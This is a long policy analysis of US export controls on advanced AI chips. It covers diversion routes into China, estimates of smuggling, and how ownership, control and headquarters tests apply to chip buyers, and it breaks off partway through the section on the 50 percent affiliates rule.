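# Beneficial-ownership and trade-secret rules against AI chip diversion, and the lessons of earlier export-control evasion

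## How AI chips are controlled and how they are diverted

AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training and running a large AI model. The American company Nvidia designs most of the powerful ones. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have continued to get them.

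Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, use or country for which nobody authorised its export. Much of it runs through companies whose real owner or real customer is hidden, so the natural response is to investigate who owns the buyer and whom it is buying for. Whether knowing a buyer's owner stops a diversion depends on how US law applies to the chip and on the route the chip takes.

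### The control system

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods with both civilian and military uses. Most goods can go to most places without a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Whether an export needs one can depend on the item and its destination, on who will receive it, or on how the recipient will use it. The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies to which specified exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS added Huawei to the list in 2019.

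Controls on AI chips start with the item, which the EAR identify by classification number. Number 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, so a server full of controlled chips is itself a controlled item. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates its H100, which was widely used in 2023 and 2024, at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, giving it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The top tier of 3A090 begins at 4,800. A chip with a lower TPP can still be controlled if it has enough performance for its area, because a designer could otherwise avoid the rule by dividing one large chip into several small ones.

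China can still buy some good AI chips legally. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described two legal routes: buying chips near the control threshold, such as Nvidia's L20 and L2, and buying the older H200 under licence. Since January 2026, BIS has considered H200 licences case by case, with volume caps, customer screening and independent testing in the United States. The committee cited reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI firms, but far fewer seem to have arrived. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, put the number that had entered mainland China by November at about 40,000.

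The EAR apply to American goods wherever they are, unlike ordinary customs rules, which stop applying once goods leave the country. They cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between parties within a single foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment. The chip controls depend heavily on this rule because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the newest regulation, notes that BIS kept the product rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips while rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing scheme from January 2025 that it had never enforced.

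One Malaysian company selling a server to another may therefore need permission from Washington, and since 19 November 2026 it normally does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to or changing hands within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. If the exporter reports the transaction, companies are exempt when either they or their ultimate parent, the company at the top of the corporate chain, has its headquarters in the United States.

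BIS has a small staff for controls that reach this far. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. The agency reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also limit what it can investigate inside China.

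### Where the seller loses sight of the goods

Nvidia designs the chips and TSMC makes them. A server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Gigabyte mounts several chips in a server and sells it, either directly or through a distributor. The buyer is often a cloud company, which owns the servers but may house them in someone else's data centre. Its customers rent time on the servers over the internet.

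With each handover, the chip designer knows less about who has its chips. Nvidia knows the server maker, the server maker knows the buyer named on the invoice, and a distributor may know little more than who paid. After delivery, a seller learns where the machines are only if someone goes to look or the machines report their location. The original destination is of little use if a machine is then moved. In a case from the end of November 2026, a server containing banned Nvidia chips had turned up in Shanghai, and Gigabyte said it had shipped that server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

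Nvidia's public position on diversion has shifted. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, and that "along the path, there are sources of leakages", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Chip firms lack information about their customers partly because they have weak incentives to look for it. Criminal liability under the export control statute requires a wilful violation, and Grunewald and Fist argue that companies therefore do only the checking needed to avoid legal trouble. BIS can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know of the violation, but is reportedly reluctant to. Chip firms have large budgets and a central position, so they could learn much more about their customers than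 they do.

Diversion can also happen before a finished product exists. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that TSMC made nearly three million chiplets (components of a larger processor) for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that had ordered them as its own. In October 2024, four years after the United States cut Huawei off from such manufacturing, researchers found one of the chiplets inside a Huawei processor. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. In this case the company deceived was the manufacturer, which had no finished Nvidia product to track.

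### Smuggling, buying offshore and renting

Smuggling means moving the hardware into China. A company elsewhere in Asia buys servers, claiming they are for local use, and sends them on under a false description. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), the servers had come from one Asian country, and the shippers had declared them as electric components before re-export to another. Malaysia had begun requiring permits for shipments of US-origin AI chips the year before, under American pressure. Chinese sellers have told reporters that cruder labels, such as tea and toys, are also used. Once the goods are inside China the secrecy largely ends, because Chinese law does not forbid their sale. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled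 chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, though they considered the sellers' stock figures unreliable.

A Chinese company can also buy the chips through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore and keep them there. The chips never enter China, and whether the purchase is lawful depends on who the buyer is. According to Grunewald, neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent may have its headquarters in China. A subsidiary that openly belongs to a Chinese group needs a licence it is unlikely to get, so the group has a reason to hide its ownership of the subsidiary.

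Chinese companies can use AI chips without owning them by renting computing time in foreign data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes one AI company that carried its training data to Malaysia by hand and trained its model there on rented servers. The company had earlier signed a rental agreement through its Singapore-registered subsidiary, but when Singapore tightened its scrutiny, the Malaysian data centre company asked it to register a company in Malaysia instead. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in Malaysia. Renting was generally legal until the rule of November 2026, which requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply Chinese companies on a large scale.

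One company may do several of these things. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. American officials suspect that it sent other servers into China, which Megaspeed denies.

### How much gets through

Nobody has a count of smuggled AI chips. The most careful public estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, which measures smuggling in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's value in H100-equivalents as its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of an H100. By this measure, 400 of the older A100 chips equal 126 H100-equivalents, and one B200 equals more than two.

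Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's. These figures cover hardware that physically entered China and exclude chips rented abroad.

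Epoch AI's figure combines two estimates, with more weight given to the first. The first starts with diversion, meaning chips that leave the legitimate supply chain. Epoch AI added up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected cases. The second estimate starts with the resale market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who use no middleman. The median is 530,000 for the diversion estimate and 700,000 for the resale estimate.

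Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of diversion is detected. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. The total would be under 190,000 if those were 80 percent of the chips diverted, and 1.5 million if they were 10 percent. Epoch AI allows for that full range and uses a median of 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those comparisons are reasonable, but they aren't evidence of how often chip diversion is detected.

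Two entries, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up about nine-tenths of the total in the list of cases. The Megaspeed entry rests on some 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited the company in late 2025. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of them at additional warehouses. If so, about 111,000 H100-equivalents drop off the list. The model's range already includes that possibility, since it runs from zero to 50,000 Megaspeed chips reaching China.

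Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate was about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS method and several CNAS numbers.

Customs records are a better check because they don't depend on anyone having caught a smuggler. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in Epoch AI's Super Micro entry, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This is a rough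 estimate, since customs records can differ for innocent reasons and not every server holds controlled chips.

In the newest estimate, from November 2026, Grunewald counts remotely accessed chips as well as smuggled ones and concludes that together they probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. He also relays a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That one network would account for about half of Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips. The claim comes from two people who know the executive, and it is unclear how far these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

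### What a buyer's owner can reveal

Ownership matters most when a Chinese group buys through an offshore subsidiary. An unlicensed sale is a violation only because the buyer belongs to that group, and a seller who knew this would have to refuse or apply for a licence. But ownership can be hard to trace. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces owners through public records, reported that Megaspeed has "a web of ultimate beneficial owners", meaning the people who ultimately own or control it, but said only that they may have ties to China.

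Smuggling is different because the buyer need not have a Chinese owner. A Malaysian citizen who owns a trading company can order servers and ship them to China, and an ownership check would correctly find no Chinese owner. The order itself is more likely to reveal the scheme. In most of the alleged cases, Grunewald observes, a little-known company ordered far more AI chips than it had any clear business use for. He also describes Chinese financing filings, which the AI developer Moonshot disputes, showing that Moonshot rents banned servers in China from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Asking why those two companies wanted AI servers would reveal more than checking who their shareholders were.

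With rented computing, even a careful check of the buyer's owners may miss a Chinese customer. The cloud company that buys the chips can be exactly what it says it is, and the Chinese customer may sign up months after the export.

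## Ownership, control and headquarters as tests of who a buyer is

The three common tests of a buyer's identity are who owns its shares, who makes its decisions, and where the group it belongs to has its head office. These tests often give different results. If a Shanghai resident owns all of a Singapore company, a bank will record a Chinese owner, but the US chip rules can treat the company as Singaporean because they depend on where companies have their head offices.

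### What each test measures

Under an ownership test, a company belongs to whoever holds enough of its shares, usually half, directly or through other companies. The test is useful because two people with the same share register will reach the same answer, though they need further rules for adding up several holders' stakes. But a share carries several rights, including rights to vote, to receive dividends and to claim whatever is left if the company closes. A company can give these rights to different people, and then the answer depends on which right the test uses.

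Whoever controls a company decides what it does. This is usually the majority shareholder, but votes, contracts, appointments and money can each give someone control without a majority of the shares. A founder may keep a small class of shares with ten votes each. An investor may have the right to choose most of the board, and a lender who can call in a loan at any time may have more say than the owners. Alibaba's listed parent controls some of its Chinese operating companies by contract because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in their industries. Control can also continue after a sale. Huawei sold Skycom, a company that did business in Iran, but still controlled it, as Huawei's chief financial officer acknowledged in 2021. Regulators usually care about who has control, but this is hard to prove because the evidence is often in private agreements or in a habit of doing what one person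 wants.

Under the headquarters test in the chip rules, a buyer needs a licence if either it or its ultimate parent has its head office in China. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company needs one because of its parent, and a Shenzhen company that belongs to an American group needs one because of its own head office. Where a company is incorporated doesn't matter, which is sensible, since Alibaba's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company with its head office in Hangzhou. It also doesn't matter who the shareholders are. Tencent, the Shenzhen internet group, is Chinese under this test even though its largest shareholder is a Dutch investment company with a little under a quarter of the shares.

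Each of these tests differs somewhat from looking for a beneficial owner. The standard definition comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. It defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf someone conducts a transaction. The definition also covers anyone with ultimate effective control over a company or a trust. There can be several beneficial owners, but each must be a human being.

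FATF sets out three steps for banks to identify who owns or controls a company. The bank first looks for people with a controlling ownership share, with 25 percent given as an example threshold. If it finds nobody, or doubts that these people are in control, it looks for people who control the company by other means. If that also fails, it records the senior manager. This last step always produces a name, but that person may not own any of the company.

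The search for a beneficial owner continues until it reaches a person, while the chip rules stop at the highest company. The Shanghai resident is the beneficial owner of her Singapore company, but she isn't a "parent company" and has no headquarters. One common piece of compliance advice is therefore slightly off target. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note for exporters, recommends analysing a customer's ultimate beneficial ownership to find Chinese headquarters. Tracing the owners will usually uncover a parent company along the way. But the rule doesn't consider the person at the end, so a seller who records only that person may have missed the company that matters.

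### Control without a majority in EU and UK law

European sanctions law has the most developed tests of control. When the EU or the UK freezes a person's assets, the freeze also covers companies that the person owns or controls, and businesses must work out which companies those are.

EU guidance treats a company as owned by whoever holds half or more of it. Below that level, it lists signs of control. These include the power to appoint or remove most of the board, a majority of the votes under an agreement with other shareholders, a contractual right to dominant influence, the power to exercise such influence without a formal right, the right to use all or part of the company's assets, and a guarantee of its debts. Any one of these is normally enough to establish control, unless the facts of the case show otherwise.

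The UK's Russia regulations contain a numerical test and an open-ended one. The numerical test requires more than half the shares or votes, or the right to appoint or remove most of the board. A joint venture split exactly in half therefore meets the EU's ownership threshold but not the British one. Under the open-ended test, a person controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that they could, if they chose and by whatever means, get its affairs run as they wish "in most cases or in significant respects".

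English judges soon had to decide what "if they chose to" meant. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), National Bank Trust, a Russian bank, was suing members of the Mints family over an alleged fraud of about $850 million. The defendants argued that the court could not give judgment for the bank because people under sanctions controlled it. Russia's central bank, which owned nearly all of National Bank Trust, was not under sanctions, but its governor and President Putin were. The Court of Appeal let the case continue for other reasons. It added that it would have found that sanctioned people controlled the bank, because the regulations set no limit on the means of control and a person can control a company through political office. The judges recognised that this might mean Putin controlled everything in Russia, but thought the government and Parliament should fix that problem.

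A month later, in *Litasco v Der Mond*, the High Court took a narrower view. Litasco, the trading arm of the Russian oil company Lukoil, had sued an African buyer for payment for oil. The buyer said it could not lawfully pay because Litasco was controlled by either Putin or Lukoil's former chief executive Vagit Alekperov, both of whom were under sanctions. Alekperov held a minority of Lukoil's shares. The judge ruled for Litasco. In his view, the test concerned the influence someone already has over a company's affairs, not what they could bring about if they wanted. The British government then issued guidance that Putin's office alone does not make him the controller of every Russian company.

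The two decisions can be reconciled because National Bank Trust belonged to the Russian state and Lukoil was a private company. The Court of Appeal is the higher court, but it did not need its remarks on control to reach its decision, whereas the point affected the result in *Litasco*.

A control test for Chinese chip buyers would meet the same difficulty. The Chinese state could probably make most Chinese companies do what it wants if it tried hard enough. If potential influence counts as control, the state controls all of these companies and the test doesn't distinguish between them. If only actual influence counts, the seller needs evidence of instructions that the people giving them have good reason to hide. A headquarters test avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on influence.

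### How the headquarters test entered the chip rules

The first chip controls, from October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could have them delivered to a subsidiary in a country to which exports needed no licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in October and in force from 17 November, closed this gap with a new paragraph in section 744.23 of the EAR.

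BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (text as of February 2025) requires a licence when the seller has knowledge that listed chips are going to a company that "is headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in", Macau or Country Group D:5. That group lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including mainland China and Hong Kong. BIS gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in another country. Licence applications for such buyers face a presumption of denial. BIS's April 2024 correction, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), extended the limits on licence exceptions (standing permissions to export without an individual licence) to the same companies, "wherever located".

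The rule then became hard to interpret. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips out of section 744.23 and into another section. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Section 744.23 still contained the headquarters test, but only for a lower tier of chips and for high-bandwidth memory. The test for the most powerful chips was in the other section, which BIS seemed to have stopped enforcing.

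Chinese companies may have bought many chips during this period. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported concern that Chinese AI firms with operations in countries like Malaysia had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without licences. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement covers companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, even when the companies themselves are elsewhere. BIS said this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it.

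BIS is probably right about the law, but a company that bought chips during its year of silence can plausibly claim that it thought the requirement had lapsed, which would make a wilful violation hard to prove. BIS also allows "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise follow the EAR to keep using and servicing chips already in place until further notice. The guidance does not define a bona fide operator, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out.

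The meaning of "headquartered" is just as unclear. The EAR put defined terms in double quotation marks. Section 744.23 does this for "supercomputer", "production" and "knowledge" but not for "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company", and it explains neither of those two terms. The introduction to the November 2026 rule follows the same pattern. Exporters must rely on the ordinary meaning, which is clear enough for Tencent but much less so for a company whose directors meet in one country while its engineers work in another.

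The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), when it had to decide which state a company belongs to for the purposes of federal lawsuits. It chose the state where the company has its "nerve center", the place from which its senior officers direct and coordinate the business. This is normally the head office, but an office where the board merely holds its meetings does not qualify. BIS doesn't have to use this approach, but it would be reasonable, because a company can't satisfy the test just by renting a room and putting up a nameplate.

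### The rule of November 2026

The headquarters test originally applied only to whoever obtained the chips, but by January 2026 BIS had begun applying it to data centres' customers as well. Under the licensing policy for chips such as the H200 (Federal Register, 2026), an applicant must list any remote users who are in China or a few other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

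The rule of 19 November 2026 goes further. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments, according to a BIS (2026) press release. BIS had previously taken the position, in a 2009 advisory opinion and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that they could not have bought.

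The rule does this through a new section 744.24, which still regulates the movement of chips. A seller needs a licence if it has knowledge, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

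12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

That is about 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. For the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is around 333 chips. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance was reportedly using in Malaysia would be more than a hundred times that. Small customers, such as a Chinese start-up renting a few dozen chips, stay under the threshold, but a company training a large model will pass it quickly.

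The threshold also applies across "linked data centres", to stop an operator from staying under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose two data centres each give a Chinese customer 400 H100s. Each provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is under the limit, but if they are linked, the total is 12.7 million. Whether two sites are linked depends on the technical details of their networks, which a chip seller can rarely assess without the operator's help.

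The licence requirement can also arise after the sale. If a data centre starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever transfers the chips, needs a licence even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing this before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a little American content does not apply. The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media.

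BIS will judge applications under section 744.24 case by case, so Chinese customers who rent are treated less strictly than Chinese companies that want to buy are under section 744.23. Morrison Foerster also object that the rule makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users. Operators who relied on BIS's old position have a decent argument, given its advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014.

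The same rule requires a licence in five countries, including Malaysia, because of diversion risk, but it exempts companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is American. A French cloud company building a data centre in Johor therefore needs a licence, while an American competitor there does not. BIS was more careful in Section 744.23, which adds an ownership test. Buyers headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries get a presumption of approval only if no Chinese-headquartered company holds a majority stake in them.

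The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to check whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls their customers, even partly or through other companies. This check is wider than the headquarters test because it includes individuals and minority shareholders. Finding a Chinese shareholder doesn't by itself create a licence requirement, but it gives the seller a reason to look harder for a Chinese parent company, or for a head office that isn't where the customer says it is.

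### Four hard cases

A Chinese citizen who founded an AI company in Beijing and still owns 70 percent of it could set up a new parent company in Singapore and move there with her senior staff. Such moves are legal and often have ordinary commercial reasons, such as access to foreign investors. The AI company Manus moved its head office from China to Singapore in 2025.

The founder still owns 70 percent of the company and still runs it, so neither ownership nor control has changed. Only the headquarters test could give a different result, and that depends on where the company is actually run. If she and her senior staff run the business from Singapore, the parent is Singaporean on any ordinary reading. If they fly to Singapore for board meetings but make the decisions in Beijing, the nerve-centre approach would still place the headquarters in China. A seller can't easily tell which is true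 from the documents, so it would have to ask where the chief executive lives, where the senior staff work and who approves large purchases.

After the move, shipments to the company's remaining Beijing office still need a licence because they are going to China, and since November 2026 shipments to its new Singapore office normally need one too. But the presumption against a Chinese-headquartered buyer no longer applies, and shipments to a data centre in a country outside the five might not need a licence. The headquarters test's biggest weakness is that a buyer can change the result by moving its headquarters.

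A Malaysian family owns 51 percent of a data-centre company. A Chinese cloud group owns the other 49 percent and can veto the budget, the appointment of a chief executive and any large contract.

An ownership test at half or more does not catch the Chinese group. It is less clear whether a control test does. A veto lets its holder block decisions, not direct them, and the EU's list of signs of control does not include a veto alone. But a holder who can reject every budget and every candidate for chief executive may end up with the ones they want. Under the UK's open-ended test, a court could well find that the company follows the Chinese group's wishes "in significant respects".

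Under the headquarters test, the result depends on whether a minority shareholder can be a "parent". International accounting standards define a parent by control rather than a percentage, but they disregard vetoes that only protect an investor's money. If BIS took the same approach, this company would probably count as Malaysian, unless the veto in practice decided how it ran its main business. The stake would be a warning sign if the Chinese group were on the Entity List. According to the risk-data company Kharon, BIS's Affiliates Rule treats "significant minority ownership" by a listed party as a red flag that calls for more checks. But BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule on hold until 10 January 2027. Even if the rule were in force, it would not cover most Chinese cloud groups' stakes if the groups themselves are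 not listed.

**A fund has silent investors.** An investment fund owns all of a cloud company. The fund's manager, a firm in Singapore, put in 2 percent of the money and makes every decision. A Chinese state investor put in 60 percent and, like the other outside investors, shares in the profits but has no vote.

The Chinese investor provided most of the fund's money but has no votes, so whether it counts as the majority owner depends on which is measured. The EU's guidance refers to proprietary rights, which suggests measuring money, while the British regulations count shares and votes separately and don't fit a partnership very well. A control test would identify the manager, as long as the investors really are silent. But an investor who provides 60 percent of this fund, and may provide 60 percent of the next one, can expect the manager to listen to it.

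The headquarters test places the buyer in Singapore, whether the fund or its manager is treated as the parent. The search for a beneficial owner works badly here because there may be no person who owns a quarter of the fund. A state investor belongs to a government, so the bank may end up with the name of a senior employee at the manager. The chip seller would learn less from that name than from knowing that most of the money came from Beijing, which doesn't count under the headquarters test.

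**An independent company has one Chinese customer.** Malaysians own a cloud company and run it from Kuala Lumpur. The company borrows money to buy 1,000 H100s, and a Chinese AI developer has agreed to rent all of them for three years, paying part of the rent in advance.

The company is Malaysian by ownership and headquarters, though it may not be Malaysian by control. The EU treats the right to use a company's assets as one sign of control, and this customer uses nearly all of the company's assets. But that reasoning would also mean that many ordinary suppliers are controlled by their largest customer, and a court would probably want to see the customer interfering in how the company is run.

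Under Section 744.24, it doesn't matter who controls the cloud company. A thousand H100s provide about 15.8 million TPP, so the seller needs a licence if it has knowledge of the contract. This is better than stretching the idea of control, because it regulates who uses the chips, which is the government's concern. But the rule still identifies the user by headquarters, so it may not reach the customer if that is the company whose founder moved to Singapore.

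### Sophgo and the limits of a parent test

In all four cases, the seller at least knows which company to investigate. TSMC did not know this in the Sophgo case, and even a perfect search for Sophgo's parent would not have helped.

The Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, whose order appeared to match the chip. BIS put Sophgo, which denies any dealings with Huawei, on the Entity List in January 2025.

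TSMC could easily tell that Sophgo was Chinese, since it was a Beijing company, but that did not make the order illegal. Chinese designers could lawfully have chips made in Taiwan if the chips stayed below the performance limits, and many did. Huawei was different, because the licence requirement that cut it off from TSMC in 2020 also applies when another company places the order. TSMC therefore needed to know whether Huawei was the real customer, and neither Sophgo's share register nor the location of its head office would have settled that. Sophgo's reported corporate ties were to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. A control test would have helped only if Huawei was running Sophgo, and Huawei would not need to run the company to get chips through it.

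One part of the FATF definition does fit the case. It covers the person "on whose behalf a transaction is being conducted", so it applies when a buyer acts for somebody else in a single deal, whoever owns the buyer. It would still need some changes, because FATF's beneficial owner must be a human being and TSMC needed to identify a company. TSMC would also have needed evidence, and the best available may have been in the chip design itself. TSMC had made an earlier Ascend processor for Huawei before the 2020 cut-off, so in principle it could have compared the two designs.

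The government's response focused on the chip. Three months after the discovery, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known in the industry as the foundry due-diligence rule. It requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. "Advanced" covers roughly the 16-nanometre generation and everything newer, which includes most phone processors, so the rule needed ways to overcome the presumption. One was for the designer to have approved or authorised status. Another was for a trusted company outside China to package the chip and confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

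This would have made Sophgo's order much harder to place. As a Chinese company, Sophgo would not have had authorised status, and its own description of the chip would not have been enough. Another company would have had to package the parts and count the transistors, or TSMC would have needed a licence. The packaging condition is useful because the performance of a multi-part processor depends on how many pieces go into it, and a factory that ships bare silicon cannot tell how many will be combined.

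The headquarters test still determines which designers face fewer checks. The rule of November 2026 removed some of the ways that designers without approved or authorised status could overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster explain that whether this change applies depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS describes the affected designers as those in places that now need a licence for advanced chips, which seem to include Singapore and Malaysia. A hidden customer would therefore have more trouble using a designer there than in 2025. A designer with approved status and a head office in a trusted country would face fewer checks, even if it was secretly working for Huawei.

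## The 50 percent rule for affiliates of listed companies

The headquarters test covers every company run from China, but BIS adds companies to the Entity List by name, and exporters check their customers against the list. For most of the list's history, the restrictions did not apply to a subsidiary that a listed company set up under a new name.

In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company that one or more of them own at least 50 percent of. Six weeks later the US government suspended the rule as part of a trade deal with China, and it is still suspended.

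### How subsidiaries stayed off the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to look at whether an affiliate was "legally distinct" from the listed company. A branch office is legally part of its company, so a listing covered it even if it traded under another name. BIS had to list a subsidiary separately because it is a separate legal person. However, a listing might not cover a branch abroad. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. The listing did not cover that office unless BIS had listed it too, or the seller had information that the goods were for the Chinese company.

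An unlisted subsidiary still could not buy on its parent's behalf. According to BIS guidance quoted by Kharon (2025), acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed party would probably violate the export controls, and this remains true during the suspension. But to apply this restriction, a seller has to find out what the subsidiary will do with the goods, which is usually harder than finding out who owns the subsidiary.

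In October 2023, BIS listed Shanghai Biren Technology, a Chinese designer of AI chips, and more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries. Kharon identified two subsidiaries that Biren formed afterward, Shanghai Biren Semiconductor Technology and Shanghai Aoyan Technology. Both gave chip design as part of their business, and a year and a half later neither was under US restrictions. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer of language models, set up a wholly owned subsidiary with 450 million yuan (about $63 million) in capital about five weeks after BIS listed it.

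Companies form subsidiaries for many reasons, and Kharon doesn't allege that these three obtained anything for their parents. Kharon also sells ownership data, which exporters would need more of under a 50 percent rule. Its evidence about Inspur, a technology group that BIS listed in March 2023, is stronger because it includes purchases. Haucore, an Inspur subsidiary that BIS had not yet listed, was receiving chipmaking equipment from Western companies, including one in California, as late as summer 2024. Haucore had earlier supplied a laser diode to an institute in China's nuclear weapons complex.

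### The rule that BIS copied

BIS took its solution from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs financial sanctions. When OFAC "blocks" a person or company, Americans must freeze its property and stop dealing with it. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is generally blocked too if blocked persons own half or more of it, even if it is not on any sanctions list. Until August 2014, OFAC applied the rule only when a single blocked person owned half or more. Since then it has added together the stakes of different blocked persons, so two with 25 percent each are enough (Morgan Lewis 2014).

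The Affiliates Rule applies this threshold to the Entity List, to a separate list of military end users, and to some of the parties that OFAC has blocked. It covers foreign companies in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate". It does not cover American subsidiaries of listed companies, or affiliates of companies on BIS's Unverified List, which names recipients of American goods for whom BIS could not complete an end-use check. BIS reasoned that these companies' subsidiaries might not have the same problem.

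The rule also ended the old geographical limit. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* notes that listing a company would now cover its foreign branches, including the Malaysian sales office in BIS's example. An affiliate that thinks it poses no risk can ask BIS to exclude it.

### Working through a chain of owners

The rule works down the ownership chain from the listed companies. If listed companies together own at least 50 percent of a company, that company is treated as listed too, and its full stake in any company below it counts toward that company's total. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb compares this to a light switch, because a company is either restricted or not, and the restrictions don't weaken further down the chain.

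Suppose a listed company owns half of P, and P owns half of Q. An investor would multiply the two stakes:

50% × 50% = 25%

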